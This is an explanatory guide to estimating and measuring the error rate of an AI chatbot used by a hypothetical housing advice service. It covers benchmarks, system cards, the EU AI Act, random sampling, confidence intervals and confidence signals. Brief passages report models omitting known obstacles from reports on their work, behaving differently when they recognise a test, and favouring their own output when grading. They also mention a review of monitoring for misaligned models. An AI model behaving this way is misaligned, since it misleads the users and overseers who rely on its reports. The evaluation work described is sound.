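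Even a combination of many benchmarks may fail to predict performance on a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Measured against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

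The 17-point gap is a reason to try both models on the service's own questions, but not a reason to expect better housing advice from Fable, because research at Epoch is as far from housing law as the benchmarks are. People should grade those trials, or at least check the grading, since Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

### What developers publish about factual errors

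When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what risks they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for factual errors based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

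OpenAI cautions that the error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, because the conversations are unusually error-prone. These rates therefore can't serve as a starting estimate. The comparison between models may also favor the new one. If two models are equally good but make mistakes on different questions, a test that includes only questions the old model got wrong will make the new model look far better. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests of resistance to misuse, where the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. How much this bias affects the comparison of factual errors depends on how many of the conversations came from Sol itself.

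An earlier kind of test would be more useful to the housing service. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in 2025 on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. An answer usually contains several claims, and one wrong claim can spoil it. If a housing answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 7.7% of answers will contain an error (1 − 0.992¹⁰). Before using a published error rate, the service has to find out whether it is measured per claim or per answer.

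A buyer also has to find out what a benchmark counts as a hallucination. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities, for example by saying it can send an email when it can't. The scores appear among the results on safe behaviour, and they match OpenAI's statement that Astra is three times less likely to make this kind of mistake. The 4.2% therefore doesn't show how often Astra gets facts wrong, such as the notice period for a lodger.

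Some honesty tests are relevant to factual errors. In one, OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that it was unavailable. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. This matters for the housing service because a model that answers from memory without saying so may give a tenant last year's rule.

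An improvement in one version may not last into the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this broad kind but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that could not open the official guidance might therefore answer without mentioning the failure. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves more carefully in tests than with tenants, published results will make it look more reliable than it is.

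System cards also become outdated quickly. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the GPT-6 card on September 22, 2026. It published a report on an updated version, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The name "Sol" therefore covered at least three versions within eight weeks. If a supplier says only that its product "runs on Sol", you can't tell which test results apply.

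Published results can also be wrong. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. The tested model may also differ slightly from the one people use. OpenAI notes that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its service for programmers, so ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because it has its own instructions and tools. The difference may be larger for the housing service, which adds several parts of its own.

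### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside evaluators can examine the evidence behind a developer's published figures. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

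OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Readers should therefore check what the assessor was allowed to examine, since an assessor can report honestly on a narrow question.

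An assessor with more access may reach a less favourable view. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one case, but it is a reason to trust what developers publish about themselves somewhat less.

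METR's review was about catastrophic harm, so it doesn't help a service estimate how many tenants will get a wrong deadline. The service could use such a report to judge how candid a developer is, but it would need another source for an error rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to state how accurate those systems are (Articles 13 to 15). High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits decisions and the courts. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer".

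Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use. These must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and deployers can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it, and specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and repeats that the instructions must declare the level and the metrics.

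The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for all such systems. A provider can comply by declaring an accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, and the deployer still has to judge whether that accuracy is good enough for its own users.

Under the Act as adopted, these articles apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check the current text before assuming that a provider must already provide these figures.

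A chatbot that only gives tenants general advice would probably not count as high-risk, so its supplier might not have to give the housing service any of this. But the service can require the same things in its contract. It can ask how accurate the chatbot is on housing questions, how the supplier measured that, which version it tested, and which kinds of question the chatbot handles badly. If the supplier can't name any kinds of question the chatbot handles badly, it probably hasn't tested the chatbot much.

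### How to arrive at a first estimate

Suppose the supplier shows the housing service a test of the finished product in which 3% of answers to common tenancy questions were wrong. Before adding any safety margin to this figure, the service should find out how many of its own questions resemble those in the test. Staff can sort 100 past questions this way fairly quickly because they don't have to check any answers.

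If a share $w$ of the service's questions resembles the test, its expected error rate is

$$e = w \cdot e_{\text{tested}} + (1-w) \cdot e_{\text{other}}$$

where $e_{\text{tested}}$ is the published error rate and $e_{\text{other}}$ is the unknown rate on all other questions. Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions resemble the test, while the other 20 concern lodgers, shared houses and similar cases. At best, the system does as well on these as on the rest, and the error rate is 3%. At worst, the staff think, it gets a quarter of them wrong. Then the error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25% = 7.4%. The service can therefore expect between 30 and 74 wrong answers a month. The true number in the invented case, about 40, lies in this range, but the service doesn't know that yet.

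The range should be wider if the supplier has changed the model since the test or has published only its best results. If the error rate on common questions could be 6% instead of 3%, the upper end rises to 9.8%. These allowances are judgements, and the service should write down the reason for each one. It can then drop the allowance for a changed model, for example, when the supplier repeats the test on the new version.

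Until the service has its own measurements, it should plan for the upper end of the range. If 74 wrong answers a month would be too many, it can start with the kinds of question the test covered and have staff answer the others. If the AI answered 800 questions of the tested kinds a month with an error rate of 3%, the service would expect 24 wrong answers.

If the service has only a benchmark like AA-Omniscience to go on, it should use the results to decide which models to try, not to estimate an error rate. Too few of the service's questions resemble the benchmark's for the formula to work. The service could then start with questions where a wrong answer does little harm, such as what the opening hours are or which form to use.

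The error rate is also only part of what the service needs to know. The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues proposed in 2025, rates a system in five areas: how well its developers have characterised its performance, how they have measured its bias and robustness, how transparent it is, how safe and secure it is, and how usable it is. The ratings are meant to accompany performance figures, which is helpful because two suppliers may both report an error rate of 3% when one tested its product on 2,000 questions from several groups of tenants and the other used 40 questions. But the ratings cannot be converted into an error rate, and a well-documented system may still be wrong too often.

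A private user can do a shorter version of this in a few minutes by looking up which model their chatbot uses and whether anyone independent has tested it on the subject. For a question that matters, a model that often declines to answer is usually the better choice, even if it ranks lower overall. If the user finds only the developer's announcement or a friend's recommendation, they can use the chatbot to work out what to ask and where to look, and take the deadline from the official website.

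## Measure the system by checking a random sample

Published evidence suggests that the hypothetical housing service will give between 30 and 74 wrong answers a month. Staff can replace that estimate with a measurement if they randomly choose the 50 answers they check each month.

### How to run the check

Auditors routinely judge thousands of payments by checking a few dozen. In its *Financial Audit Manual*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) tells them to write down in advance what counts as an error, which items their conclusion will cover, how they will select the sample and how large it will be.

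The housing service can start by defining a wrong answer as one that would make a tenant who followed it miss a deadline, lose a right or pay money they did not owe. Clumsy wording alone would not count as an error. Staff should agree on the definition before they read any answers, because those who like the system will otherwise find reasons to excuse the borderline ones.

Next, the service lists every answer sent to tenants that month and has a spreadsheet pick 50 at random. Taking the first 50 would miss the effect of an update made on the 20th, and letting staff skip long answers would leave out those with the most room for mistakes.

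The checker then works out the right answer from the legislation or official guidance, preferably before reading what the AI wrote. The passages the system cited aren't a reliable standard, since the search tool may have found a repealed rule. Sometimes nobody can establish whether an answer is right. GAO tells auditors to count such an item as an error, unless it makes no difference to their conclusion. This is strict, but it stops people from quietly leaving hard cases out of the results. If two answers in a sample of 50 were wrong and one was unresolved, the service would report 3 errors in 50, or 6%.

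Finally, the staff compute a range for the error rate and look into the cause of each error. They repeat the procedure the next month with a new random sample.

### Why checking suspicious answers gives no error rate

Staff can misjudge the overall error rate if they check only the answers that look wrong, as they will be tempted to do. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers look suspicious and 10% of these are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the other 800. Each group then contains 20 wrong answers, so the overall error rate is 4%. If staff check 50 suspicious answers, they find five errors on average, compared with two in a random sample of 50, which is good for the tenants concerned. But they would estimate the error rate at 10% and learn nothing about the other 800 answers, which contain half the errors. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if staff are suspicious of awkward phrasing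 and most of the errors are in fluent answers.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what checks prove when nothing is known about how the checked answers were chosen. Two errors in 50 checks prove only that at least two of the 1,000 answers are wrong and at least 48 are right, so the error rate could be anything from 0.2% to 95.2%. Random selection narrows this range because it makes the unchecked answers likely to resemble the checked ones.

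The staff can still use their suspicions if they sample at random from both the suspicious answers and the rest, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers. Say suspicious answers make up 20% of the total. The staff check 25 of them and find two errors (8%), then check 25 others and find one (4%). The estimated error rate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.8%. Dividing the three errors by the 50 answers checked would give 6%.

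Sampling separately from groups of outputs may improve precision only slightly. Choi and colleagues simulated such audits on a multiple-choice test, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 checks split equally between the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. Splitting the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, but a plain random sample of 200 would have been off by only about 2.8. Plain random sampling is therefore a sensible default for measuring accuracy, and the estimate should exclude any checks the service sets aside for catching errors.

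### What 50 checks can show

If the staff find two errors in 50 answers, the observed rate is 4%, but another random 50 might have contained none or five. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For small samples the Wilson interval is a good choice:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

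Here $\hat p$ is the observed error rate, $n$ is the number of checks and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Errors found | Observed rate | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50 | 0% | up to 5.8% (one-sided 95% bound) |
| 2 in 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 12 in 300 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |

If the true error rate is $e$, the chance that 50 random answers are all correct is $(1-e)^{50}$. This falls to 5% when $e$ is 5.8%, so 5.8% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate when the sample contains no errors. After a month with no errors in the sample, the system could therefore still be sending out 58 wrong answers a month. Even at the true rate of 4%, the staff will find no errors in about 13% of months, so a clean month after a manager edits the instructions is weak evidence that the edit helped.

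The usual textbook formula takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For two errors in 50 it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, and for no errors it gives 0% to 0%, as if the system were perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that these intervals contain the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also compares methods and favours Wilson intervals for small sets of answers that are either right or wrong.

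Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many checks. The 300 checks in the last row would take the service six months, and the result would describe a single system only if nothing important changed in that time.

### Setting a pass mark in advance

Sometimes the service only needs to decide whether the system is good enough to keep. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling. You fix the number of checks and the number of errors you will allow, then accept or reject the whole batch. GAO gives pass marks for auditors who can tolerate an error rate of 5%. A system with exactly that rate has about a 10% chance of meeting each pass mark. The last two columns of the table show how often better systems would pass.

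| Answers checked | Errors allowed | Pass rate if 4% are wrong | Pass rate if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 16% | 64% |
| 78 | 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 105 | 2 | 20% | 91% |
| 158 | 4 | 24% | 98% |

The invented service's system has an acceptable error rate by this standard, but it would usually fail. The pass marks protect tenants from a bad system but also reject many tolerable ones, so a system's failure does not prove that its error rate is above 5%. A service that wants more certainty needs an even larger sample. At 95% confidence, for example, GAO requires 58 checks without an error instead of 45.

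The service also must not change the test after seeing the result. If it responds to one error in 45 answers by checking another 33 and applying the rule for 78, a system that gets exactly 5% wrong has a 14% chance of passing instead of 10%, because it gets a second try. GAO tells auditors not to add items to a failed sample and then read the result off the same tables.

### Combining the checks with the starting estimate

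The service's starting estimate from published evidence is still useful after the first 50 checks, and Bayesian updating combines it with their results. The service describes its belief about the error rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), where $a$ and $b$ act like counts of wrong and right answers already seen. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$.

Suppose the service starts at 5%, near the middle of its earlier range, and decides that this estimate is worth 20 checks. That is Beta(1, 19). Its staff then find two errors and 48 right answers, which they add to the two numbers:

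$$\text{Beta}(1+2,\ 19+48)=\text{Beta}(3,\ 67)$$

The new mean is 3/70, or 4.3%. Given the starting estimate, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 0.9% and 10.1%. After six months with 12 errors in 300 checks, the distribution would be Beta(13, 307), with a mean of 4.1%, and the starting estimate would hardly affect the result.

The starting estimate matters a lot if the service gives it too much weight. If the supplier reports two errors in a test of 200 answers and the service counts these as its own, it starts from Beta(2, 198). After finding two errors in 50 answers, it would still put the error rate at 1.6%, although the rate in its own sample is 4%. Since a supplier's test may not fit the tenants' questions, its 200 checks should count for far fewer. The service has to judge how many fewer. Bowyer and colleagues avoid that judgement by starting from Beta(1,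 1), which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. From that start, two errors in 50 would give a mean of 5.8%.

### Checking a few claims in a long document

A reader may have time to check only five claims in a long AI-generated briefing. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask what it means if all five are right.

Suppose the document has $n$ claims, $f$ of them false, and the reader picks $b$ at random. With ten claims and two false ones, the first check misses both with probability 8/10. If it does, nine claims remain, seven of them true, so the second check misses with probability 7/9. Continuing to the fifth check gives

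$$\frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{6}\approx 0.22$$

The flawed document therefore passes 22% of the time. The general formula counts the ways to pick $b$ claims from the true ones and divides by the ways to pick $b$ from all of them:

$$q=\binom{n-f}{b}\Big/\binom{n}{b}$$

If the document has 80 claims and still only two false ones, $q$ rises to 88%.

The reader wants to know the reverse, namely how likely a document that passed is to contain no false claims. Bańka and Chudziak call this the predictive value of a pass. Imagine 200 documents of ten claims, half of them flawless and half with two false claims. All 100 flawless ones pass, and so do about 22 of the others, so 100 of the 122 that pass are flawless, or 82%. With documents of 80 claims, 88 of the flawed ones pass as well, and the share drops to 100/188, or 53%. If $p$ is the share of flawless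 documents before any checks, the formula is

$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

The reader's confidence in the longer document rose from 50% to 53%, so they learned almost nothing from the five checks. With the same number of checks, a longer document is more likely to pass, and passing is weaker evidence. To bring the predictive value to 80%, a reader must check five claims in a ten-claim document but 40 in an 80-claim document. To reach 90%, they must check seven claims in the shorter document and 53 in the longer one.

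The figures also depend on how often the briefings are flawless to begin with. If 96% of an organisation's long briefings were flawless, a pass would raise the probability that a given briefing was flawless only to 96.5%. The reader could reasonably trust the briefing, but almost entirely because of the organisation's record.

The more harmful a mistake would be, the higher the predictive value should be before a document is accepted. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, accepting a document makes sense when the predictive value is at least $L/(V+L)$, where $V$ is the benefit of accepting a flawless document and $L$ is the loss from accepting a flawed one. If the loss is five times the benefit, the threshold is 83%, and even the ten-claim document with five checked claims falls just below it.

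The problem is worst when errors are few. When the number of false claims grew with the length of the document, reaching a fifth of all claims, the predictive value fell only from 82% at ten claims to 76% at 80.

Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on artificial documents assembled from claims that people had already labelled as supported or not. The results matched the formula closely, as expected, because the simulation drew claims at random and used a perfect checker, as the formula assumes. They did not test documents written by AI or checks by real people. They also did not account for some claims mattering more than others, or for errors often having a common cause. A briefing that relies on one bad source may have 15 false claims, and five random checks would find at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. If the briefing's only error is a wrong court date, five checks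 will probably miss it. The reader doesn't know how many claims are false, so it helps to calculate the predictive value for one, two and five false claims.

### When the checkers miss errors

The example so far assumes that the service's staff catch every error in their sample, but real checkers miss some. Suppose they catch 80% of errors and never mark a right answer as wrong. An observed error rate of 4% then means a true rate of about 4%/0.8 = 5%, or ten more wrong answers a month than a 4% rate would give.

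Checkers who also raise false alarms need a fuller correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. If $o$ is the share of answers the checker flags, $c$ the share of wrong answers it flags and $a$ the share of right answers it flags by mistake, the true error rate is

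$$e=\frac{o-a}{c-a}$$

If the staff catch 80% of errors but also flag 2% of right answers, an observed error rate of 4% means a true rate of 2.6%. The service therefore needs to know how often staff make both kinds of mistake before it corrects the observed rate.

One way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This should worry the housing service, because its model's typical errors include leaving out an exception. The correction also needs the false-alarm rate, which Litvak did not measure.

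The service could plant 20 wrong answers among those its staff review. If the staff catch 16, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. An observed error rate of 4% could then mean a true rate between 4.4% and 6.8%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from reviewing only a sample of answers.

Human reviewers may well do worse than 80%. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits. More than a fifth of the drafts in that test were wrong, compared with one in 25 in the housing service, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback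 reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Planting errors may reduce this effect as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. In an experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays contained it. If reading legal answers works similarly, which these experiments don't show, the service should plant missing exceptions as well as wrong dates. It should also keep planting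 them, because a catch rate measured while planted errors keep people alert will be too high for months without them.

### Letting an AI model do the checking

An AI checker could read all 1,000 answers, which removes almost all the sampling error. But the checker also makes mistakes, and these matter more when errors are rare. *SALUS* (2026) used AI agents to look for mistakes in a set of database questions with model solutions. On a random sample of 200 that people had labelled, the agents flagged 91% of the wrong solutions and 11% of the right ones. After correction for the agents' mistakes, the estimated error rate for the whole set was about 39% (interval 33% to 45%).

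The correction works there because errors are common. If a checker with the same two rates checked the housing answers, it would flag about 14% of them, more than three times the true error rate, and most of the flagged answers would be correct. A small mistake in the checker's assumed rates would also noticeably change the corrected figure. If the service believed that the checker flagged 10% of correct answers when it actually flagged 11%, it would estimate an error rate of 5.2% instead of 4%.

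Measuring an AI judge well enough to calibrate it takes a lot of human work. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of models on a text-based test, with one model answering and the other judging. In only six pairs would calibrating the judge have taken fewer human checks than measuring the answering model directly with a random sample. On a second test, with images, this was true of no pairs. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many human checks as measuring GPT-5.5 directly. A judge that accepts nearly every answer looks accurate when most answers are right, even if it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. These calculations assume that people can easily find enough wrong answers to test the judge on, so they understate the work of calibrating it when wrong answers are hard to find.

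The cases used to test the checker must also resemble those it will judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that a checker may do worse on some kinds of case than others, so its results on a convenient test set can make the correction inaccurate. The paper recommends drawing the test cases the same way as the main sample.

If a checker flags nothing, no correction can help, because $o$, $c$ and $a$ are all zero and the formula divides zero by zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic gate passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

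In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, not to the notes. The judge's scoring form also had no category for mistakes in the order itself, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". This is one company's account of its own product, and other gates may work much better. But anyone running a service whose dashboard shows no failures should plant a few wrong answers and check that they show up.

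### Errors that a random sample can hide

Some errors are so rare that 50 checks will probably miss them. If one answer a month could cause a tenant to lose their home, a random sample has a 5% chance of including it. After a year without such an error in 600 checks, the rate could still be 0.5%, or five a month. To show that it is below 0.1%, the staff would need about 3,000 checks without such an error, which would take five years. To look for severe errors, they can instead write difficult test questions about evictions and put them to the system. This can show that the system makes such errors, but not how often they reach tenants.

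Other errors are concentrated in one topic. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 answers concern lodgers and 25 of them are wrong, while only 15 of the other 900 are. The overall error rate is 4%, but the rate for lodger answers is 25%. A random sample of 50 contains about five lodger answers, and in almost a quarter of such samples all five will be right. Even if one is wrong, the interval for the lodger error rate runs from 4% to 62%. The service can pool a year's checks by topic or draw a separate sample of lodger answers. GAO similarly advises auditors of organisations with several offices to draw a sample and reach a conclusion for each office if the offices don't share one system of controls.

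A single fault can also cause many errors. Say 30 of the month's 40 wrong answers come from one repealed rule in the collection. The random sample still estimates that month's error rate correctly, because each answer had the same chance of selection, but it is a poor guide to next month. If someone removes the rule, the rate falls to 1%, and if another outdated rule joins it, the rate might reach 7%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which answers were sampled, not for changes like these.

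That is why it is worth finding the cause of each error. A checker who traces one wrong answer to the repealed rule can search for every other answer that used it and find 30 errors from a single check.

Repeated faults make the interval too narrow if staff draw groups of answers instead of single ones. If they pick ten tenants and check five answers for each, one misunderstanding can produce five errors. If errors for the same tenant have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 checks give only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Drawing single answers from the full list avoids this.

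### When to discard old results

The service can pool its monthly samples only while the system stays essentially the same. It can't combine samples from before and after a new model, a rewrite of the instructions, or a change in the law, which can make a previously correct answer wrong. The old error rate may also not apply if tenants start asking about different things, even if the system has not changed.

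The people running a service may not learn that its model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on a chosen version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek, for instance, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name.

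Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months. The hosting company Fireworks had nine across 14 services, and OpenAI had none across 19. Almost all the suspected changes were in models with downloadable weights. No provider confirmed a specific change, so some may have been false alarms or harmless hardware changes.

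This alarm costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. Neither method shows whether the housing answers have become better or worse.

The monthly sample can take months to reveal a rise in the error rate. At an error rate of 4%, the staff will find five or more errors in about one month in 20, so five is a reasonable threshold for investigating. But if the rate doubles to 8%, they have only a 37% chance of finding five or more in the first month, and a 75% chance of doing so at least once in three months.

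The weekly set of fixed questions shows changes sooner, because its results don't depend on which questions tenants happen to ask. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on such a set and on a fresh one that differs from it. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of questions for which the type of outcome changes, for instance from answering to referring the tenant to staff. If this happens for six of 60 questions, drift is 10%, and someone should read those six, since the change may be an improvement. The measure misses an answer that switches from two months' notice to one, because the system answers both times, so staff must also mark the answers right or wrong.

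Ideally, the service does this before an update reaches tenants. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking any new version that fails the tests until someone has reviewed it. The service can hold back an update only if its supplier lets it keep using the old version in the meantime, which is worth putting in the contract.

After an update, the old results may still be useful, and the Beta distribution lets the service keep the old average but give it less weight. Six months of checks had produced Beta(13, 307), equivalent to 320 checks with an average of 4.1%. If the new version does about as well on the fixed questions, the service might count this history as 20 checks and start again from Beta(0.8, 19.2). If many answers have changed, it should discard the history and plan for a higher rate until it has new checks.

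### Checking ten answers

A person who uses a chatbot at home can do a small version of this in an evening. They list the factual questions they have recently asked it and choose ten with a random number generator. Choosing from memory would skew the sample, since people remember the impressive and absurd answers. They then check each answer against a source the chatbot didn't supply, and note the date and the model.

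Checking ten answers can expose a bad system. If three are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 11% to 60%, and the person should stop relying on the chatbot for that kind of question. If all ten are right, the error rate could still be as high as 26%. A chatbot that gets 4% of such questions wrong will get all ten right two times in three, and one that gets 20% wrong will do so about one time in ten. Someone who started from the service's estimate of 5%, and gave it the same weight as 20 checks, would lower it only to 3.3% after seeing ten correct answers.

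## Read confidence and uncertainty signals

A random sample can show that about 40 of the hypothetical housing service's 1,000 monthly answers are wrong, but not which 40. To find them, staff need information about individual answers, which they may get from uncertainty signals. An uncertainty signal is anything that indicates how likely an output is to be wrong, such as a percentage, a label or a hedged sentence.

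### How a system produces a signal

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities a model gave to the letters A to D and scaling them to add up to 100%. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence score.

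Token probabilities measure how strongly a model favours one text over others. In longer answers, this differs from how strongly it favours a claim, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same claim, such as "two months' notice" and "notice of two months". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant often skews these probabilities. Many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the probabilities.

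Anyone can instead measure agreement by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers mean the same thing. If four of five answers are "two months" and one is "one month", the agreement is 80%. This measures how stable the answer is, but the service has to run the model five times. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence, the probability that one particular answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread over all possible answers. Suppose the leading answer comes up 50% of the time. If a single alternative makes up the other half, an adviser has only one point to settle, whereas a split among ten alternatives suggests that the model is guessing.

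The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn that it may partly reflect the wording of the request. Models can also express doubt in words. Across five models, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that hedged wording separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities or agreement did.

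### Calibrated confidence and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Researchers usually measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a useless one.

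Suppose a system gives five answers. The three right ones have confidence scores of 90%, 80% and 60%, and the two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 60% and 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A confidence signal can be perfectly calibrated and still not help you decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 60% of its answers right and marks every answer 60%. The marks match the model's accuracy exactly, but right and wrong answers get the same mark, so AUROC is 0.5. Similarly, the housing service could truthfully print "96% reliable" under all 1,000 answers. The adviser would learn the error rate but have no reason to check one answer before another.

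The reverse also happens. On rheumatology questions, a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.81 even though it was badly overconfident, according to *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026). Its expected calibration error was 0.33. To compute this measure, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

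Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. If half of a system's answers are marked 90% confident but only 70% of those are right, and the other half are marked 60% confident and 60% of those are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

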